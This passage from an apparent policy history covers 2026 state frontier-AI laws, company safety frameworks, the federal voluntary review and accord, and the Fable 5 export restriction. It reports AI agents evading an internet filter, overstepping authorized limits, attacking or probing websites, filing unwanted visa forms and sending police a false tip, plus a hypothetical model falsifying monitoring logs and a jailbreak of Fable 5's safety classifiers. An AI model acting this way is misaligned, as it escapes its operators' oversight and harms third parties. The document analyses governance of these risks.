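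Two less noticed clauses give the federal executive some influence. The first lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting incidents are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document, but if it makes that choice and fails to comply, it violates the state act. Federal guidance is not normally binding, but this clause would let California enforce it. The second clause suspends the act where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a federal department bought Heron on condition that Larkfield keep certain test results secret, the contract could therefore override part of the state act without any action by Congress.

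### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced this test with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also repeats much of California's wording, including the finding about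 voluntary frameworks, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York gives an agency a much larger role. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can issue rules to implement the act and may consider extra reporting or publication requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident. The act does not expressly let the office change the 10^26 threshold or set a limit on risk, so a rule that did either would probably be challenged in court.

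From January, a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York only if it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the act gives the office no criteria for refusing one, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which would hardly deter a company with $500 million in revenue, but the attorney general can also seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

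Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third state law on the same template. Its penalties match New York's, and it requires a similar disclosure statement, which developers must renew every year. Both states give developers 72 hours to report incidents. If Larkfield's engineers discovered at noon on 1 March 2027 that Heron had been falsifying the logs used to monitor it, and the incident met the definition, their reports to New York and Illinois would be due by noon on 4 March, and their report to California would be due by 16 March.

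Illinois's main addition is an audit requirement, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the notable difference from the other two laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish frameworks from January 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year from the same date. A committee version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

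The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version.

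The audit checks whether the developer complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework. For Heron, the auditor would check whether Larkfield ran the cyber test, recorded the result and applied the 5% limit. If Larkfield had set the limit at 50%, the auditor could not fail the company for choosing a bad limit. But the report must also assess internal controls in detail, so it might show that nobody with authority had reviewed the choice.

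### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on auditing. SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly does not require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant but does not settle the case. A developer might therefore pay for such an audit to improve its chances in court.

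AB 1405 regulates auditors more widely. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by January 2029, and from then on auditors must register before selling covered AI audits. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if they have a financial or business interest that would compromise their independence.

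California regulates auditors but does not require frontier developers to have an audit, while Illinois requires an audit but has no register of people qualified to perform it. A developer could hire an auditor designated by California for its Illinois audit, but the Illinois duty begins in January 2028, when California's agency may only just have published its criteria and the register could still be a year away. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", in his office's statement *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

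### Who decides what

| Provision | Fixed by statute | Left to an agency | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, all three states | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for most duties | Recommending changes | Nothing, except how large a model to train |
| Framework | Ten topics; duties to publish it, follow it and review it yearly | New York can require companies to send it in | Dangerous capabilities, tests, limits and safeguards |
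| Changes to the framework | Publication with a justification within 30 days | Nothing | Whether to tighten or loosen it |
| Release | A public report by the day of release | New York can require more information | Whether, when and to whom to release |
| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | The reporting system and which federal rules are equivalent | The first judgment on whether an event qualifies |
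| Risks of internal use | A summary every three months unless another schedule applies | New York and Illinois must agree to another schedule | What to assess; in California, also the schedule |
| Disclosure statement, New York and Illinois | A current statement and payment, required to operate | The form, extra questions and the amount due | Nothing |
| Audit, Illinois | Every year from 2028, by an independent auditor | Nothing on the choice of auditor | Which auditor to hire and what to redact |
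| Auditors, California | Independence rules; registration from 2029 | Criteria for designation; fees | Whether to have an audit |
| Penalties | Maximum amounts | Whether the attorney general sues | Nothing |

The statutes turn Larkfield's release rule into law, but Larkfield still controls the rule. In Heron's case, the states require Larkfield to have a cyber test in its framework only if it considers cyber capability a potential catastrophic risk. Larkfield then picks the 200 programs, the 5% limit and the people who interpret the result.

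### Anthropic drops a pledge to pause

Anthropic used this freedom eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective on 24 February 2026, removed the company's 2023 promise to "temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Anthropic's main justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, so if it slowed down alone, it would fall behind without making the world much safer. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still covers safety reviews, including regular risk reports and external review,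 and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In April, version 3.1 specified that the company remained free to pause, which is much weaker than an obligation to do so.

An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. The insider conceded that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such pledges were worthless. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but it withdrew its promise to pause while competitors were not pausing, which is when such a promise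 is most valuable.

SB 53 probably did not apply to the change. Anthropic (2026) called the policy voluntary when it announced the new version, and it had published a separate SB 53 compliance framework in December 2025. Even if that framework had included the dropped pledge, the act would only have required Anthropic to publish the revision and its reasons within 30 days, which it did on the day of the change.

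### OpenAI and the Astra models

OpenAI, by contrast, restricted its own work that summer although no statute required it to. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

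After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company also paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The two-week pause, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

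OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and trained or filtered the public version to refuse advanced cyber requests. The company's 2023 draft framework, since replaced, would have barred further development of Astra if OpenAI itself judged that the model still rated Critical with these restrictions in place.

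Another pause followed later in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools, and their tool use in general, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

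On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### What state law would have changed

SB 53 was in force during all of these events, but the New York and Illinois acts were not yet in force. The table applies all three as if they had been fully in effect.

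| Decision | Would state law have required it? | Would state law have made it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | No | Only if the pledge was in the framework the law enforces |
| OpenAI tightens controls on Astra | Only if its framework did | Not at the time |
| OpenAI pauses training in August and September | Only if its framework did | No |
| OpenAI releases Astra with limits on cyber use | Only if its framework required the limits | Yes, by the day of release |
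| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Only if its framework did | No |

The statutes were most relevant to the decision to release Astra. They required OpenAI to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, along with any general restrictions on using the model, by 3 September. OpenAI voluntarily announced the possible Critical rating 27 days before that deadline, but another developer might wait until the last day.

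The three statutes give the public more information about a model that a company considers safe enough to sell than about one it considers too dangerous, because companies must publish test results only once they release a model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly in testing, so the public has no right to a report on it. If OpenAI kept using the model internally, it would have to send officials a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks, but that summary would be confidential.

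It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the 20 September incident. It happened during training, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply. But nobody was hurt, so the incident would count only if the agent had deceived OpenAI and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Getting around a filter is not necessarily deception, and a query to a chatbot may have been harmless. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the incident counted. If it did, and OpenAI discovered it the same day, a report was due in California by 5 October. Under the other two laws, it would have been due by about 23 September.

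From 2028, an Illinois auditor could check whether OpenAI had followed its framework when it rated and released a model like Astra. The finding might arrive a year after the release, but it could still influence how carefully the company handles its next model.

### A legal minimum, or rules written by the regulated

Supporters of these laws can reasonably say that they set a minimum that did not exist before. A large developer can no longer withdraw its framework altogether, refuse to explain a change or knowingly mislead the public about its compliance. Neither a developer's new chief executive nor a new governor can cancel these duties, whereas Trump ended the federal reporting duty on his first day back in office. The laws also apply to companies that never signed a voluntary commitment.

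Leaving the content to companies also has a practical advantage, because they can update it quickly. A test for cyber capability can become useless within months, and developers' employees are usually the first to know. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. No legislature could revise a statute that often. But companies can also use this flexibility to weaken their frameworks, and the first of those five versions removed the pledge to pause.

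The main objection is that the laws reward vague promises. If Larkfield's framework forbids releasing a model that breaks more than 5% of the programs, a release at 7% could cost it $1 million. A competitor whose framework only promises to "consider" the results could release a model that breaks 20% without violating anything. Larkfield takes the greater legal risk by being more precise, so its lawyers will advise it to be vaguer. New York may be able to limit this, because it requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how developers handle each topic. Publication also lets customers, employees and journalists compare the two companies' frameworks, if enough of them read them.

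No public evidence shows that the risk of liability has weakened any framework so far. Anthropic dropped its pledge soon after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and a company that keeps its voluntary promises in a separate document faces less risk of liability under the act. However, companies may then put their stronger commitments in the policy that no state enforces and use safer wording in the one that an auditor checks.

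In the delegation model from the earlier history, the disagreement depends on how far the companies' goals differ from the legislature's. The states have delegated to the companies, which know the most about their models but probably have goals further from the legislature's than an agency's would be. With R = 3, a fixed statute gives the legislature an average loss of 3. If a company's goals differ by 2.5, delegating to it gives a loss of 6.25, and the legislature would have done better to write the limits itself, even badly. If publicity, whistleblowers and the threat of a stricter law reduce the difference to 1.5, the loss falls to 2.25, and delegating was better than a fixed statute. Nobody has measured this difference, and California's first summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

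Anthropic's own explanation is the best argument that the states delegated too much. A statute is the obvious remedy for a collective action problem because it can bind all developers at once. The three states required publication and reporting but let each developer set its own limit on risk, so a careful developer still has to worry about a careless one. To set a common limit, legislators would have had to choose a number and defend it as models changed. They would also have needed a governor willing to sign the bill, and in 2024 Newsom vetoed even a bill whose ban on release contained no number.

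## April to October 2026: the voluntary federal review and the White House accord

While states were writing company frameworks into law, the Trump administration was making agreements with developers to see new models before release. One developer's decision about its own model prompted much of this work.

### Mythos Preview and the new testing agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Fortune (2026) describes the recipients as trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks. A restricted release gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get a comparable tool.

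OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because of what people might do with it, whereas Mythos had already shown the ability that worried Anthropic. As in 2019, the developer made every decision itself. No statute required the restriction, and on 2 June Anthropic gave access to another 150 organizations. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber together reshaped the administration's approach to AI.

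The administration also added developers to an existing review arrangement. By early June, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit new models to CAISI for review before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, making five developers in total.

### From an "FDA for AI" to 30 days

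Before the order took shape, some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The comparison implied a mandatory licence, because the FDA has to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. But the draft order that reporters saw in May already ruled out mandatory licensing, as does the signed version.

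Under the May draft, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The White House invited AI executives to a signing on 21 May and cancelled it hours beforehand. Lennett attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of the American lead over China.

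Trump signed the order privately 12 days later. BGR found two notable differences from the May draft. The 90-day window had shrunk to 30 days, and officials now had to consult NIST through the Secretary of Commerce instead of directly. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, because Trump had signed practically the same document. His reading of the text is fair, but the shorter window could matter a great deal to testers, who may need more than a month to find out what a new model can do with the right tools.

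In 2026 the maximum review period shrank by two-thirds in under two weeks, and the public knows about the companies' role in the change only from press reports. Carmakers in the 1970s, by contrast, had to ask Congress for their longest delays, and Congress debated them openly.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The White House text of section 3 gives three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

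Clause (a) directs them to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes the designation and must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn its model's result without learning what the test contained. Since the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

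Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose those partners.

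The last of these resembles Anthropic's method for Mythos, except that officials now help choose who gets early access. The Mondaq analysis points out that the order sets no criteria for choosing. Another section directs CISA to help get such models, where appropriate, to operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Officials therefore have reason to move a model through review quickly as well as to test it thoroughly.

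Clause (c) disclaims any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under another law ten days later. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government. If the NSA director designated a model by mistake, the developer would need some other law to challenge the decision.

Larkfield, the invented developer, might plan to give Heron to a group of banks and hospitals on 31 August 2027 and to the public in September. In June it asks the government whether Heron is covered. Larkfield can't tell from its own test, in which Heron broke 14 of 200 programs, because the NSA uses a different benchmark. The NSA director designates Heron, Larkfield agrees to the full period, and government access begins on 1 August.

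On 20 August officials discover that Heron can break into a records system that many hospitals use. They can tell Larkfield, warn the system's maker and suggest giving the maker early access. The order gives them no power to keep testing after 31 August or to stop the September release. It sets no limit on how dangerous a covered model may be and no consequence for a bad result. Larkfield might still agree to wait because the finding alarms it too or because it fears government action under another law.

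### The framework that the White House did not publish

On 4 August, three days after the deadline, White House staff went through a draft of the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also mentions various smaller companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room, and reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. The administration finalized the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News.

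Outsiders therefore know the draft's contents only from people who attended briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that the draft covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The draft reportedly excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download, and did not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

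If these reports are accurate, the framework defines covered models differently from the order, which ties coverage to a cyber threshold and does not mention whether a model is open or closed. Within two months, officials narrowed the category in one respect and made it vaguer in others, and people outside the briefings could not comment on the change. South Korea's ministry, by comparison, took comments for 40 days on the decree that set its threshold.

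Axios also reported that the government would keep submitted models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that a mix of officials, rather than one agency, would run the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. They would also limit employees' access during the 30 days. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use of an unreleased model, which the state laws only require companies to report on. Engineers at Larkfield who had come to rely on Heron for their daily work could lose it for a month.

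The administration did not give a clear public reason for keeping the framework secret. Forlini could not tell whether it was protecting national security, avoiding comment from outside experts or doing something else. The order supplies a reason for classifying the benchmark, since a published test could show attackers which weaknesses the NSA looks for and let developers train their models to pass. Companies also want officials to protect their trade secrets. These are good reasons to withhold test questions and model details, but much weaker reasons to withhold the definition of a covered model or the way officials choose trusted partners, because publishing those would not help anyone break into a computer.

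Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Critics who want more regulation and those who want less found similar faults. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who has long opposed heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who was sponsoring a bill on federal oversight, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that the public could question its work.

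Nolan reports that some smaller developers and some developers of open models worried that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and did not know whether they could submit their own models to get the same status. Exclusion from the review could also help them, because they would face fewer obstacles while catching up. It is hard to say which effect would be larger without knowing whether the government lets companies advertise that officials have reviewed a model.

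Nolan adds that the exclusion covers the open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review would probably not have reached the Chinese developers anyway. The exclusion matters more for an American company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because publishing them would take the model outside the review and is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

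### The White House accord of 29 September

By late September, after the summer's incidents, leaders of AI companies were suggesting that the industry slow down. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the six as Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Elon Musk (xAI) and Greg Brockman (OpenAI). Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing, was not among them.

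The signatories promised what the accord calls four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December, officials and the companies added dates, according to a White House statement cited in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to prevent unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How much risk is too much |
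| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
| External auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | The auditor's qualifications, methods and access |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What the directors must do about a serious finding |

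The accord has no legal force, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and does not require companies to publish the audits.

None of the four layers sets a rule for when a model can be released. If an auditor found that Larkfield's monitoring had missed half of Heron's successful attacks, Larkfield would have promised to fix the monitoring but could still release Heron in the meantime. The board committee might object, and independent directors may take such a warning more seriously than managers with a launch date to meet. But the committee would have to use its own judgment, because the accord sets no limit for it to apply.

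The signatories promised to hire auditors by December, about a year before the nearest legal equivalent, the Illinois audit requirement, takes effect. But the public may never see the auditors' findings, and a company that missed the deadline would face no statutory penalty.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that publishing the commitments could let the FTC punish companies that break them. Lawyers had suggested the same about the 2023 commitments. An investigator could easily check whether a company had hired an auditor, but the FTC would have to be willing to bring the case.

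### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its three vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described part of their job as reconciling fiercely divided Cabinet factions.

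The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). This started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026). At the meeting, the task force formed committees and planned a study of AI risks by the president's science advisers, but it did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton said that Sacks would lead the study (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). Sacks, whose objections helped to delay the June order, will therefore have a large say in how the government describes the risks.

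Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, oversee the accord. Michael has to design a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Earlier incidents had already shown the need for one. Between May and August, an Anthropic model meant to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip, which the company did not detect until late September.

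After these disclosures, the task force's leaders announced that companies had to report incidents immediately and that delays would "not be tolerated", but they had no new legal power to enforce this. Two days after the first meeting, Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists a legal duty to notify the government among the questions in the reported charter.

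Its most detailed work so far is a set of voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. Hoefer (2026) explains the central definition in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*: a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant action that compromises the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices also cover near-misses, and the agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

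This definition is wider than California's, which generally requires an injury or a deception that raises catastrophic risk. The 20 September incident, in which OpenAI's agent got around an internet filter, would probably meet the federal definition if the action was significant, but it is doubtful whether it would meet California's. The federal practices are voluntary, but if California designated them under SB 53, they would legally bind any developer that chose to follow them instead of the state's reporting rules. A company might avoid this option because a candid report could help someone who later sues it.

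Progress on testing has been less visible. CAISI, now called CAISSI to fit Trump's new terminology, has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned a few months later. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on models, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings, while others expect closer contact with the president to bring it more influence and money.

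The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton. It targets foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who exploit American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. It therefore adds little to the oversight of developers' release decisions. The next step on the accord was the December meeting that set the dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still called the accord "nonbinding".

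### Could a company refuse the review?

A developer can legally refuse to participate, but the Mondaq analysis predicts that the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage will make participation close to compulsory. Thierer called the voluntary character of the order a "continuing fiction".

A rough calculation shows how this pressure could work. If Heron would earn Larkfield $2 million a day and the review delayed its release by the full 30 days, refusing would save $60 million. If the government responded with a restriction that kept Heron off the market for 200 days, Larkfield would lose $400 million. On these invented figures, refusing makes sense only if it raises the chance of such a restriction by less than 15 percentage points. If the restriction lasted 18 days, the length of the one Commerce imposed on Anthropic in June, Larkfield would lose only $36 million in sales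 and would still gain by refusing, even if the restriction were certain. Much of the threat's force therefore comes from developers not knowing in advance how long a restriction would last.

The review might also cost less than $60 million. If Larkfield still had a month of its own preparations to finish, giving officials access during that month would not delay the release. This overlap is less likely because the request is for models that are nearly ready for release.

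The pressure to take part is greatest on companies with closed models, federal contracts and foreign customers, a group that includes most of the leading American developers. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot easily tell whether any company has refused a review. The framework reportedly does not cover open models, and a company well behind the leaders would probably not be invited.

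### Pressure for a statute

The review and the accord promise more than the government had at the start of 2026, which makes a law less worthwhile under the pre-emption model described earlier. But the promise can change legislators' minds only if they believe it, and the administration has made it hard to check. It has kept the framework private, its testing centre has stopped publishing, and the accord's auditors will report to the companies. A public framework with public results would have been a better argument against a statute.

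The companies have not treated the voluntary measures as a substitute for legislation either. On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits. The Decoder notes that mandatory review would also favour large, well-funded companies, so OpenAI's motives may have been mixed. All six executives signed the accord, which states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

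The task force may still give the administration some time, because members of Congress who would rather not vote on AI can wait for its recommendations in February 2027. Those who already want a law seem unimpressed. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Trahan complained in October that the task force lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorization.

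Voters also increased the pressure in November by giving Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if doing so slows development. He still expects a strong bill to struggle, because Trump can veto it.

The voluntary measures are more likely to influence what a statute contains than whether Congress passes one. Cato notes that some proposals already in Congress, like the accord, rely on internal controls that independent auditors check. A bill based on the accord would start with the written support of six large companies. But the accord sets no limit on risk and includes no power to stop a release, so the bill's sponsors would have to add both, probably against opposition from some of the same companies.

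## June and July 2026: the government restricts two model releases without a release statute

While officials were still designing the voluntary review, the administration restricted the release of new models by two developers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Congress had passed no law on releasing frontier models, so officials used an export-control statute with Anthropic and persuasion with OpenAI.

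### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from launch to return

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set these classifiers so cautiously that it expected them to block many harmless requests.

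American and British officials had helped look for weaknesses before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the US government had also approved the release, although no law required its approval.

Within three days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards were meant to stop it from looking for. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

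Accounts of the next few hours differ. David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and Anthropic refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

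The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or any "foreign person". The requirement applied "until further notice" and carried criminal and civil penalties. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

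Over the next two weeks, Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily and trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon had found. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex and to the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

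Anthropic made promises in return. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organizations. Anthropic separately announced that it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for government research. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

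### How serious was the weakness?

According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lutnick's first letter mentioned a risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but gave no details. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The complaint was therefore partly about the company's attitude, and testing the model could not have resolved that part.

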